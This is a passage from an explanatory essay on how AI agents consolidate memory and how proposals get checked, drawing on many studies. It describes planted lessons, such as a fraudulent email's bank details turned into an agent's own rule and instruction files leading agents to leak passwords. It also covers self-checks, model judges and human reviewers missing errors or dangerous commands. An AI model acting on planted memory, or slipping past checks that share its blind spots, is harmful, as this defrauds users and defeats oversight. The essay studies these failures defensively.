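Dreaming can also produce a map of what an agent knows. In Anthropic's largest experiment, Opus 5 agents wrote a wiki about the internal documents of Stainless, a software company that Anthropic had bought. The collection had about 350,000 files and 420 million tokens, far more than a model can read at once. Over 128 sessions, each building on the one before, the agents explored the files, wrote linked pages, merged duplicates and checked claims against the original documents. A shared log helped them coordinate.

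Anthropic then tested the results on 25 questions and scored the share of grading criteria that the answers met.

| What the agent could use | Score |
|---|---|
| Wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| Wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search of the original files | 53% |
| Search and wiki, lowest reported score | 54% |
| Search and wiki, highest reported score | 61% |

More dreaming made the wiki much better, but even after 128 sessions an agent with only the wiki did worse than one with only search. The wiki was most useful as a guide to the originals. Adding it to search raised the score by eight points, or two questions out of 25, and saved about 20,000 tokens per question.

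Those savings first have to make up for the tokens used to build the wiki. If each of the 128 sessions used a million tokens, the company would need to ask 6,400 questions before it saved as many tokens as it had used. It might still build the wiki to get better answers, but it would also have to keep updating it as the documents changed.

The wiki's value depended on the questions. In one test on legal documents about company mergers, more than half of the 24 questions required information from several files, and many involved judgement or arithmetic. An agent with a wiki scored 87%, compared with 73% for one with only search. In another legal task, where most of the required points could each be found in a single file, the wiki brought no clear gain. In a third, ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes became a 68-page wiki of 203 kilobytes, 1.77 times the size of its sources. 机器之心 compares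 this wiki to the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is as large as the empire itself.

A wiki can also fail because of how the agents divide the work. When Anthropic had several agents summarise a set of contracts, the agents all wrote to one shared table of terms and overwrote each other's entries. A legal brief based on this wiki contained only 41 of the 57 facts it needed. Claude then studied the failures and rewrote the instructions so that each contract got its own page, written by a single agent, which quoted the terms word for word. The next brief covered more of the facts, though the improvement might be smaller with other contracts because the new instructions came from failures on the same task. The remedy was to compress less, which fits the general pattern that a summary works best when it stays close to the original.

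Some memories go at the top of the agent's memory, which the harness loads into every session, so the agent doesn't need to search for them or know that they exist. But a wrong note there also reaches every session, and a model is less likely to follow instructions when the list is long. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, therefore loads at most the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its main memory file. A dream can help keep that part short by moving details to other files and leaving links.

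### Searching the record instead

If search does so well on its own, a company could skip consolidation and give the agent its old transcripts, as Kumar, who writes for the software vendor Hatchery, argues. Compressing a record means deciding what to keep before knowing what the agent will need, and some of what is discarded will matter later. An agent that searches the full log can decide what is relevant once it has the question. Kumar reports that this approach equals or beats specialised memory systems on all the major memory benchmarks, and that dreaming adds nothing for strong models.

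Anthropic's results support part of this argument. Search alone beat the wiki alone, and the wiki added little where single files held the answers. But combining facts in advance helped on the merger questions, and the *Pokémon* agent probably would not have searched its transcripts for the location of a building it was sure about. A dream can go through all the notes, including those the agent doesn't doubt and so wouldn't check.

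The record may also be less useful than it seems. theahura's company had built a product around session transcripts, but *Agentics* (theahura, 2026) reports that letting agents search old transcripts didn't improve their work on programming tasks when they had other sources of context. Mining the transcripts automatically didn't help much either unless a person took part. Perhaps the finished code already contains most of what matters from earlier sessions. An agent that handles suppliers produces no such code, so its transcripts may be more useful.

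### Training an agent to consolidate

The dreams described so far use a general model with written instructions. *Auto-Dreamer* trains a model specifically to rewrite memory and judges its work by whether another agent then does better.

The system has two parts. After each session, a writer model adds notes to a memory bank, each with a link to the trajectory it came from. It doesn't look at any earlier notes. Every eight or ten sessions, a second model, the consolidator, takes the new notes together with any older ones that the agent has recently used. It can search the bank and open the original trajectories. It then writes a new set of notes that replaces the whole selection:

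new bank = (old bank − R) ∪ S

R is the set of selected notes and S is the replacement. Here a note disappears unless the consolidator writes its content again, whereas most memory systems keep a note until something deletes it. The bank therefore tends to stay small.

During training, the consolidator writes several alternative replacements for the same notes, and an agent tries new tasks with each. Each replacement earns a reward:

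r = U(S) + α·[U(S) − U(S with some notes hidden)]

U is the agent's average score, and α sets the weight of the second term. Suppose the agent scores 0.6 with all the notes and averages 0.5 when a random part of them is hidden. The hidden notes were useful, so the bracket is 0.1. If the score stays at 0.6, they were redundant and the bracket is zero. If it rises to 0.65, they were harmful and the bracket is −0.05. Training makes the consolidator more likely to write sets of notes that earn high rewards.

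In one task, an agent had to find the animal with the longest lifespan and then the one with the shortest. In notes from earlier tasks, the writer had named both a crocodile and a sea turtle as the longest-lived animal, and had wrongly described how to select an elephant. An agent with these notes copied the faulty instruction, got an error message and repeated the attempt 16 times. The consolidator had replaced the notes with advice to compare the available animals, and an agent with that advice finished in three steps. For Norvik, the equivalent would be to replace "always bills twice" with "compare equal invoices with the delivery notes".

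The table shows success rates in percent when the memory started empty and grew as the agent worked. The untrained consolidator follows the same procedure but has not learned from rewards.

| Test | No memory | Best rival | Untrained consolidator | Auto-Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 28.7 | 34.1 | 31.4 | 41.1 |
| ALFWorld | 30.8 | 58.4 | 59.2 | 60.2 |
| WebArena (websites) | 44.6 | 52.0 | 46.6 | 52.3 |

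The lead is large only on ScienceWorld, the environment where the consolidator trained, although on different tasks. Training also added 5.7 points on WebArena, where the consolidator had not trained, but just one point on ALFWorld. The memory saving is clearer, with a bank about a twelfth the size of the best rival's on ScienceWorld and a sixth the size on ALFWorld. On WebArena, though, an existing method that stores reusable workflows came within 0.3 points with a bank of about the same size.

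On ALFWorld tasks that involved examining an object under a lamp, the trained consolidator sometimes dropped the locations the agent needed.

On ScienceWorld, consolidating after every ten sessions gave better results than consolidating after every session or every 20. One session gives the consolidator too little to compare, while 20 may be more than it can work through. The agents on ScienceWorld and ALFWorld ran on a model with only nine billion parameters, and a stronger model might need fewer notes or cope better with messy ones.

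The reward measures whether notes help, not whether they are true. True notes usually help, but a false rule can also raise the score if the training tasks happen to favour it. If every pair of equal invoices in those tasks were a duplicate, "Norvik always bills twice" would earn the full reward. The consolidator can check the original trajectories, but its training rewards it for doing so only when that improves the score. A company that trained a consolidator on its own work would need test cases where tempting shortcuts fail, such as equal invoices for genuine half-deliveries.

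### Consolidating into the model itself

Training changes Auto-Dreamer's consolidator, but the memories the consolidator produces are still text. Other researchers want to store new knowledge in the weights of the model that performs the tasks. Google Research's *The sleep framework*, which Ali Behrouz and Vahab Mirrokni introduced in October 2026, adds a sleep phase in which a language model integrates new facts and improves its reasoning. One aim is to limit catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old knowledge. McClelland and colleagues thought the neocortex avoids this by learning slowly. *Language Models Need Sleep* is a similar proposal.

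Knowledge in the weights has an advantage over notes because the agent doesn't have to find it. Notes help only if the right one reaches the model at the right time. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent framework that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle but loaded only six memory entries before seeing each task. When a puzzle came back, those six entries included the right rule in only 40 of 154 cases. A model that had learned the rules wouldn't depend on which entries were loaded or use tokens to reread the rules in every session.

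The disadvantage is that an accountant can't read or delete what the model has learned, as they could a line of text. They can only question the model, and its answers may not reveal what it will do, because agents can judge an action correctly and still act wrongly, as Lin, Cao and colleagues found. This kind of sleep produces a changed policy, so the company has to test it as it would any new policy. The tests have to cover many cases besides those about Norvik, because an update can also change behaviour unrelated to the new facts.

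It is also harder to reverse. Suppose the model updates its weights every night and learns the false rule on 3 May, and the company discovers the error on 30 May. Restoring the weights from 2 May would remove the rule, along with everything else the model has learned since. The company could repeat the later updates with the error corrected, but only if it still has the transcripts.

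## Errors that rewriting introduces, and checks on what is stored

The false note about Mount Moon came from a mistake during play, and a dream corrected it. Rewriting can also create false lessons, even when everything the model reads is correct.

### Correct solutions, worse memory

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, tested this with puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, a test of abstract reasoning. Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, and the model has to write a program that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The researchers took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory. They gave the model correct solutions to these same puzzles, one at a time, and had it update its stored lessons after each one. After ten rounds, its accuracy on the 19 puzzles had fallen from 100% to about 54%. (The paper's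 abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the text and figures show that it is the success rate.)

The fall from 100% probably exaggerates the harm. GPT-5.4 may solve some of the 19 puzzles only some of the time, so it would miss a few on a second attempt anyway. Over ten repetitions, accuracy averaged 55.8% with lessons updated after every puzzle and 70.0% with lessons written in one pass from all the solutions, although the one-pass lessons had kept accuracy at or near 100% in the original run.

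A fairer comparison uses 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory. Its average accuracy over ten runs was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. With the ten-round memory, it never solved 13 of the puzzles, though it had solved each of them at least once without memory. A puzzle that the model solves half the time would go unsolved in all ten runs only about once in 1,000 cases, so the lessons seem to have steered it away from solutions it could otherwise find.

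Newer models also improved at first and then declined. Four of them ran in a coding agent that could freely read, revise and delete its own memory. The table shows the percentage of 50 test puzzles they solved.

| Model | Without memory | At its best | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

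Sonnet 5 ended eight points above its no-memory level, so its memory still helped. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended ten points below theirs. The declines from the peak may be smaller than they look, because ten points is only five puzzles and the peak, as the best of several measurements, is partly luck.

The problem also appears outside these puzzles. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published memory systems on shopping, science and app tasks, and each system's performance fell below its peak in at least one setting. Long prompts don't explain the decline, since adding as many as 790,000 tokens of other puzzles to the prompt lowered scores by less than four points.

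### How a lesson goes wrong

One cause is that the model groups examples wrongly. The puzzles came in six types, such as finding the largest object in a grid or working with objects inside a frame. The model often merged examples of different types into one lesson when it had to consolidate at every step. When it could choose what to keep, it stored clean examples of all six types, but only after seeing 568 examples. The invoice agent would make the same mistake if it combined Norvik's half-deliveries and another supplier's true duplicates into one lesson.

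A lesson can also lose the conditions under which it applies. Two ALFWorld tasks are similar, moving an object and cleaning an object before moving it, and lessons about one misled the agent on the other. In a series of 15 science tasks, a single memory covering all the tasks so far collected overgeneralised lessons about five times as fast as separate memories for each task.

The third cause is overfitting, in which a lesson describes the examples instead of the method behind them. After repeatedly consolidating puzzles of one type, the model still solved exact repeats but failed on simple variations. Similarly, the lesson "Norvik always bills twice" fits last week's invoices perfectly because it describes only those invoices.

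A single bad lesson can lower performance. In a simulated online shop, a stored workflow led the agent to keep clicking to the next page of results instead of buying the product. Deleting that workflow raised the success rate.

### Why one pass and raw records did better

A model that reads all the examples in a single pass can compare them before it decides which belong together. If it updates its memory after every example instead, the first lesson rests on one case, and each later version starts from the previous one. Losses also build up with each rewrite, so a detail with a 95% chance of surviving each rewrite has only about a 60% chance of surviving ten.

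Zhang and colleagues tried to separate these effects by restricting what GPT-5.4 could do at each update. The model received 400 correct solutions, one at a time, and then attempted 50 new puzzles of the same types.

| What the model did with the solutions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Had no memory | 38.6% |
| Wrote lessons and could edit earlier ones | 43.2% |
| Added lessons, with earlier ones in view | 50.0% |
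| Added and deleted lessons, but could not edit them | 64.0% |
| Added lessons without seeing earlier ones | 70.0% |
| Kept the solutions themselves | 76.6% |

These figures don't clearly support the paper's claim that editing in place is the most damaging step. Forbidding edits added about seven points, and hiding the earlier lessons added another 20. Those lessons apparently biased how the model read each new solution. When it updated after every eight solutions, hiding the earlier lessons no longer helped. Each of the three restricted versions also appears to have been run only once, so the gaps between them are uncertain.

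Less frequent updates also helped, as they did up to a point for *Auto-Dreamer*. When the model updated its memory after every 32 solutions instead of after each one, its accuracy rose from 43.2% to 59.0%. *AtomMem* (2026) compared two rules for updating facts from long conversations. One rewrote a fact whenever new information concerned the same item, which led to 959 rewrites. The other rewrote a fact only when new information contradicted it, which led to 301 rewrites and better results.

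Overwriting memory can erase even the record of an agent's most recent mistakes. *AMBER* (2026) followed web agents after a site had rejected an invalid action. When agents rewrote their memory at every step, only 26% of runs still had the rejection in memory at the second step, and fewer than 1% at the fifth. These agents repeated a rejected action 1.95 times on average, compared with 1.29 times for agents that only added to their memory.

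In ordinary agent tasks, agents often did better with records of earlier runs than with lessons. GPT-5.4-mini completed 91% of ALFWorld tasks with records in its prompt, 75% with the best of three lesson-writing systems, and 52% without memory. But Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of AppWorld tasks with one lesson-writing system and at most 70% with records. The researchers had also summarised each record separately, so these results are evidence against merging records but not against shortening them.

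### When keeping everything fails

Keeping every solution works for puzzles because a correct solution stays correct. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated agents that had to pick the right tool for each task while the right choice changed without notice. After the right choices reversed, an agent that kept every entry in use did worse than one with no memory (21% against 31%, figures Bronsdon also reports). In a similar test with users' preferences, the rates were 13.8% against 83.7%.

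Simple programs made the choices in both tests, so the results show what happens to an agent that trusts its old entries, but not how often a language model would trust them. In a third test, a language model answered questions about facts that had changed. It scored 58.3% when every version of a fact stayed in use and 89.0% when only the latest version did.

Their method, also called TEPA, gives each entry a key, such as "Norvik's address", and a value. New evidence with the same key supports the entry if the value matches and conflicts with it otherwise. After s supports and f conflicts, TEPA estimates the entry's reliability as

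q = (s + 1) / (s + f + 2)

TEPA withdraws an entry if q falls below 0.3 after at least five observations. Under this rule alone, an address confirmed by ten invoices would stay in use until 25 others had contradicted it. TEPA therefore also withdraws an entry when its recent success rate drops below 34%, which takes only a few failures. Withdrawn entries go into an archive, and the agent can restore one if the old value returns.

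In the tool test, the success rate with TEPA was 95.0% after the reversal. In the preference test, a version with extra checks did about as well overall as no memory, so it removed the harm but added no benefit.

This doesn't contradict the puzzle results, because an agent can keep every record without using all of them. Archiving is also safer than overwriting. In *PACMI* (2026), a system that rewrote entries in place answered only 42% of questions about earlier states correctly, mostly because it had lost the old values.

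TEPA depends on recognising that two entries concern the same thing. That is easy for an address, but "Norvik always bills twice" and "Norvik ships orders in halves" share no obvious key. Agents also need a model that can use the current value. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) found that a small model chose a tempting wrong answer on 61–66% of questions, whichever of four kinds of memory it used. With a stronger model, the rate fell substantially only for the memory that stated the current value explicitly, from 64% to 49%.

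### Linking each lesson to its evidence

If each lesson links to the records behind it, a reviewer can see how much evidence supports it. The rule about Norvik would link to two pairs of invoices. A system that requires links can also reject entries with no source. In *StaleBench* (2026), one memory system stored the entry "the user is likely interested in cycling", which did not come from any statement it had received.

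Links are also useful when a fact turns out to be wrong, because other lessons may depend on it. *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026) corrected facts in agents' memories but kept the conclusions the agents had drawn from them. The agents then answered 90.7% of later questions correctly, and deleting those conclusions as well raised the figure to 99.6%. *PACMI* automates this by following the links from a changed fact to everything that depends on it. It made three errors on 300 questions, compared with 29 for the next-best method, and the whole difference came from questions that assumed an outdated fact.

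A lesson can have a correct link to its source and still be out of date. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026), a stored constraint linked to its true source, but a newer record had withdrawn that source. The agents could check only some of their six memories and often relied on the old constraint without checking it. Decisions became accurate again when rules chose which memory to check. *When Nothing Announces the Change* (2026) describes a different case, in which an app's data changes without any message to the agent. Links can't reveal such a change, so the agent has to read the app's current data before it acts.

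### Staging and testing a lesson

Staging holds a new lesson back until a person or program approves it. Anthropic's dreams feature does this by default for a whole memory store. TEPA does it for single entries, keeping each one as a hypothesis until at least three observations support it. The delay helps only if new evidence arrives in the meantime or somebody tests the lesson.

Vali (2025), in *Active Dreaming Memory*, proposes testing each lesson on an invented case. The system works in four stages:

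1. It groups similar failures.
2. A language model writes a general rule for each group.
3. The model makes up a new situation in which the rule should help.
4. The system simulates following the rule in that situation, and stores the rule only if the simulation succeeds.

In one example, a server refused a request that lacked login details. The system wrote a rule that such services may require authentication, tested the rule on an invented service and stored it. The agent then included the login details and succeeded.

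Without the test, the success rate fell from 78% to 45% on navigation tasks and from 85% to 65% on tasks that used online services. Some untested rules were superstitions, such as avoiding all red objects because one had been near lava. Another version of the system, which stored the raw failures instead of rules, scored 65% on navigation and 85% on online services. Untested rules were therefore worse than raw failures on both kinds of task, while tested rules were better only on navigation.

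Others need to confirm these results. The paper is a preprint by a single author, and some of its figures don't agree. For instance, the text gives the system a 30-point lead over one that only retrieves past records, but the results table shows 25 points. Vali also reports, from an analysis of 100 consolidations, that 4.2% of rules were wrong but passed the test. No whole number of wrong rules gives that percentage, either out of 100 or out of the 65 that passed.

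The design also has a weakness, because the same model writes the rule and invents the test. Vali describes how the system approved a rule that all online services use the same login method, after testing it on an invented service that used that method. The invoice agent's simulated cancellation had the same flaw.

A good test must also include cases where the rule should not apply. One version of TEPA runs three trials: a task where the lesson should help, a changed task where it might do harm, and an unrelated task that it should not affect. The lesson passes if it succeeds in the first trial and at least one of the others, so it can pass even if it does harm in the second trial, which would matter most for Norvik.

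The company could avoid the problem of invented cases by applying the rule about Norvik to last year's invoices, as long as its records show which pairs were genuine. If one in five of Norvik's equal pairs is genuine, a single random pair has only a 20% chance of showing that the rule is wrong. The company would need 14 random pairs for at least a 95% chance, because 1 − 0.8¹⁴ ≈ 96%.

### Maintained memory against plain records

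*DreamBench-SWE* (Singh, 2026) combined most of these checks in one memory system for programming agents. The system never deletes raw records. Between sessions, it derives lessons from them, links each lesson to its evidence, resolves contradictions and marks outdated lessons. It also replays past work with changes to see what would have happened, and sets aside for review any lesson that lacks enough evidence. When the agent starts a task, a filter rejects any lesson that is outdated, replaced, too risky or meant for a different part of the code.

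The benchmark has 60 tasks, each spread over three sessions. In the first two, the agent comes across something it will need later, such as a reviewer's instruction to put a particular marker in all future exports. In the third, it has to write code that passes only if the marker is exactly right. The marker is arbitrary and doesn't appear in the final instructions or the files available to the agent, so the agent can get it only from memory. Other tasks test whether the agent still uses a fact that has since been replaced, or applies a reviewer's comment too widely.

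An agent running on GPT-5.5 attempted each task three times with each kind of memory. Singh ran a separate follow-up on the same tasks, with the analysis fixed in advance. The table shows how many of the 180 attempts succeeded.

| Memory | Original study | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | 21 |
| Verbatim record of each earlier event | 89 | 82 |
| Maintained lessons | 80 | not tested |
| Maintained lessons and raw records | 95 | 83 |
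| Mem0, set to store text word for word | 20 | 97 |

A useful memory clearly mattered, but maintaining it had no clear benefit. Chance could easily produce the difference between 95 and 89 (p = 0.52), although this does not prove that the two methods are equally good. Mem0's lead in the follow-up was not robust either. Its rise from 20 to 97 suggests that a memory product's results can depend heavily on the exact setup.

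Even maintained memory's lead of 95 to 89 over verbatim records comes from six tasks that Singh considers invalid for comparing memories. In these tasks, the agent had to ignore a misleading lesson or hold back for lack of evidence. It succeeded in all 18 attempts without memory, in nine with maintained memory, and in none with verbatim records. In the other 162 attempts, it succeeded 89 times with verbatim records and 86 times with maintained memory. The six tasks can't show that memory helps, but they suggest that an accurate record can mislead an agent.

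Many of the tasks also favour verbatim storage, because success depends on reproducing an exact piece of text. Maintained memory did better on tasks about which file to edit and which files a program generates from it, succeeding in seven of 12 attempts, while verbatim records succeeded in none. But on tasks about outdated facts, where maintenance should help most, it succeeded in eight of 21 attempts, compared with 13 for verbatim records.

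Removing one check at a time from the version with only maintained lessons had small effects. Successes fell from 80 to 79 without marking outdated lessons, to 77 without counterfactual replay, and to 72 without the retrieval filter. They rose to 88 without the step that resolves contradictions. Singh does not treat any of these differences as proof that a check helps or hurts. Singh also designed a version without the evidence requirement but did not run it, so the benchmark does not show whether that check works.

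With a stricter filter, which had a higher threshold and room for only three lessons, successes fell from 80 to 42, or from 95 to 78 when the agent also had raw records. The three-lesson limit may explain part of the drop, but a filter that rejects needed lessons can be worse than no filter.

### Planted lessons

Some false lessons are planted deliberately. The Agentic AI Foundation's article *Your agent's memory is a software supply chain* warns that stored text can act like a program, because an agent may turn a note into an action. An instruction file can contain useful advice, but it can also lead a programming agent to leak passwords.

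Consolidation can make planted text look more trustworthy. Suppose the invoice agent receives an email, apparently from Norvik, with details of a new bank account. In the log, this is an unverified claim from an outside sender. If the overnight review shortens it to "Norvik has a new bank account", the claim becomes one of the agent's own rules, and the wording no longer shows who made it.

Several of the checks would miss this fraud. The link to the email is genuine, so it helps only if the system also checks who wrote the email. Replaying last year's invoices would not expose the fraud, because none of them involves the new account. A person reviewing the lesson could catch the fraud by calling Norvik on a number the company already has, but only if the reviewer can see where the claim came from.

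*When Does Memory Help?* (2026) tested the effect of outdated records by corrupting some of the records from which agents built their memories. Fixed text patterns rejected many of the bad records, but a language model accepted them. The measured harm was 0.20 with the language model and at most 0.05 with the patterns, though the 0.20 figure was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This test did not cover attacks, and an attacker could write text that fits the patterns.

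The agent can also treat its memory more cautiously. Zhang and colleagues used an automated method to improve the instructions of a model whose stored lessons had degraded. The new instructions were to treat stored strategies only as tentative hints, and accuracy rose from 47.9% to 66.3%. But general distrust can also make agents ignore good memories, which they already do. In *When Does Memory Help?*, agents could see the correct value in 55 cases but acted on it in only 30.

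A company can be stricter about the few facts an attacker would most like to change. For example, it could have the harness take bank details only from its verified supplier records, so that no stored lesson can redirect a payment.

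## What a check must know that the proposer does not

The rule about bank details works because the harness compares each payment with a record that the sender of a fraudulent email can't change. If the harness asked the invoice agent whether the account looked right, the agent might consult the note that the email had planted. A check helps only if its verdict depends on something that differs between correct and wrong proposals.

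Suppose a check approves 95% of correct proposals and 20% of wrong ones. Each approval multiplies the odds that a proposal is correct by 95/20 = 4.75. A check that approves 80% of both leaves the odds unchanged, however careful its explanations sound. The overnight simulation of the Norvik cancellation also left the odds unchanged.

Some answers are easier to verify than to find, so a check doesn't always need new facts. Working out which of 40 invoices add up to a bank transfer of €6,300 is hard, but anyone can check a proposed answer by adding. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, studied 37 models on nine kinds of task and found that checking helped most in mathematics and logic. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found that, on very difficult mathematics, models judged the steps of their own solutions correctly more often than they produced correct steps. But a checker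 can't work out how many deliveries Norvik made just by reasoning about two equal invoices.

| Checker | What it may know that the proposer doesn't | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Nothing, unless it looks something up | Repeats its own mistakes |
| A different model | Facts and skills the proposer lacks | Shares mistakes that both models learned |
| A formal verifier | Everything that follows from a fixed set of rules and facts | Approves whatever the rules fail to forbid, and rejects correct proposals it can't prove |
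| A person | The purpose of the task, and events that no system recorded | Stops reading closely after many requests |

### Asking the same model again

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six small open-weight models answer questions about medical images. They then asked each model, in a fresh conversation, whether its answer was correct. On average, the models approved 71% of their own wrong answers. Each model was also more likely to approve its own errors than errors from the other five, even after the researchers allowed for some models being more lenient and some errors being harder to spot.

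Solving the problem again from scratch did not help much, because models that could not see their first answer still made the same error or a compatible one in 79% of cases. More specific checks worked better. When the first and second answers disagreed, the model turned the disagreement into a single question about the image, such as which side a shadow was on. A fresh copy of the model answered that question without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned the observation into a verdict. This withdrew 24% of the wrong approvals, but also 12% of the right ones. Like refutation by probing, it makes the verdict depend on one observation that could prove the proposal wrong.

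Where a proposal appears in the conversation also affects how a model judges it. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on code and computer actions. The models rated an action as safer and more correct when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when a user presented the same action in a new conversation. In one test with insecure code, this placement made approval five times as likely. Simply telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, and longer reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

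A harness can avoid this bias by sending each proposal to a fresh copy of the model, which has not seen the conversation. But the copy still tends to miss the same errors as the original. When Jin and colleagues used fresh copies, their models still favoured their own errors.

Asking a checker several times runs into the same limit. Suppose a checker misses 20% of wrong proposals. If each miss were pure chance, three separate checks would all miss only 0.2³ = 0.8% of them. Suppose instead that the checker always approves one wrong proposal in ten and approves the others one time in nine. A single check still misses 20%, but three checks miss 10.1%, and no number of checks can bring the rate below 10%. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes this limit and recommends measuring a checker on the proposer's own errors, because a checker that is excellent on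 random errors can be poor on those. Khullar and colleagues give a similar warning, since the bias they found was weak or absent when models judged work that was not their own.

### Asking a different model

If two checkers each miss 20% of wrong proposals and their misses are independent, 4% of wrong proposals get past both. If the second checker misses 70% of what the first one misses, 14% get past both. Adding the second checker therefore raises the share of errors caught from 80% to 86%, instead of 96%. Either way, the company pays the full price for the extra check, and either checker can wrongly reject a correct proposal.

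Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√[p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂)]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between the misses, which is 0 if they are independent. In the example, 14% corresponds to ρ = 0.625.

| Correlation ρ | Both miss, if each misses 20% | Both miss, if each misses 10% |
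|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.26 | 8.2% | 3.3% |
| 0.36 | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| 0.625 | 14.0% | 6.6% |
| 1 | 20.0% | 10.0% |

The same researchers measured the average correlations of 0.36 for two models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. They had 15 open-weight models judge whether fixed claims were true, using classifiers trained on the models' internal activity. Yet the share of false claims that both models accepted hardly changed, falling from 9.8% to 8.9% with one type of classifier and rising from 8.4% to 8.9% with another. The table suggests that a more accurate checker usually helps more than one from a different company.

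*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. Among 71 models on one leaderboard of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Some of this agreement is probably because certain wrong options are tempting to anyone. Errors were more similar among models from the same company, and also among accurate models from different companies.

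When one model judges another, it approves the errors they share. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much more two models' answers overlap than chance would produce given their accuracy. They then had nine judge models mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them (the average correlation between similarity and marks was 0.84), and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from a small model in its own family as correct, and 67% of those from a Llama model, although the Llama model had done better on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51% against 41%). Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

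Hiding the author's name doesn't stop a judge from favouring its own answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges did, and seeing which model had written each answer made little difference.

A large panel can't make up for shared errors either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges is roughly

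k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

Nine judges with an average correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and even an infinitely large panel would be equivalent to only about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong answer. The best single judge did about as well as the panel on one set of questions and better on two others. The answer counted as correct was the one most of 100 people had chosen, so some of the shared errors may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

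Measuring checkers only in pairs can also hide how often all of them fail together. Suppose each of three checkers misses half of all errors, and any two of them both miss a quarter. The share that all three miss could then be anywhere from zero to a quarter. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models in the study failed together on 5.2% of the mathematics problems, compared with the 2.3% expected from their pairwise correlations. The 5.2% is a rough figure because it comes from only 17 problems.

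A different model can still help as a checker. Lu and colleagues found that models improved another family's answers more than their own, and that stronger models made better checkers for other families but not for themselves. In that study, one of the two models had produced the answers being checked, while Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge claims from elsewhere. Changing the checker may therefore remove a model's leniency towards its own work, but not the mistakes both models make about the world.

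A company can detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge both a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If two models both accept both claims, they must share an error. A company could test the invoice agent's checkers with the claims that Norvik made one delivery and that it made more than one. But if both checkers accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and the test misses the error.

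### When nearly every proposal is correct

Suppose the invoice agent proposes 1,000 write actions, of which 20 are wrong. A check catches 80% of the wrong ones and rejects 5% of the correct ones.

| | Check stops | Check approves | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong actions | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Correct actions | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 65 | 935 | 1,000 |

Only 16 of the 65 stopped actions are wrong, so about three out of four alarms are false. The check is still useful, because it reduces the share of wrong actions among those that go ahead from 2% to 0.4%. False alarms outnumber errors because 980 of the 1,000 actions are correct and the check stops 5% of them. If 200 of the 1,000 actions were wrong, the same check would stop 200 actions, and 160 of them would be wrong.

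In the original case, half the alarms would be genuine if the check rejected only 1.6% of correct actions. As agents improve, a growing share of alarms will be false unless the check becomes more selective too. The remaining errors may also become harder to catch. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that checkers rejected far fewer wrong answers from strong models than from weak ones. Wrong answers from weak models often contained contradictions, while those from strong models followed consistently from an early mistake.

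Whether the 49 false alarms matter depends on what happens to the 65 stopped actions. If the agent can look up more evidence and try again, the false alarms do little harm. If an accountant has to read each stopped action, the accountant may start approving them automatically after a week when most were fine.

### Asking a person

The best measurements of human review come from Claude Code, which used to ask its users for permission before running most commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the result "approval fatigue", and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. That figure alone doesn't prove that users were careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% of the commands were fine.

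Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of a permission request. The testers rejected it 143 times (13.6%). They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate automatic check that now replaces most of these requests, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

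Adding human review to the classifier would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to only 89.6%. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers caught six of those. The testers would have caught about 16 if their misses had been independent of the classifier's. People and programs can make correlated errors too, perhaps because some commands look harmless to both.

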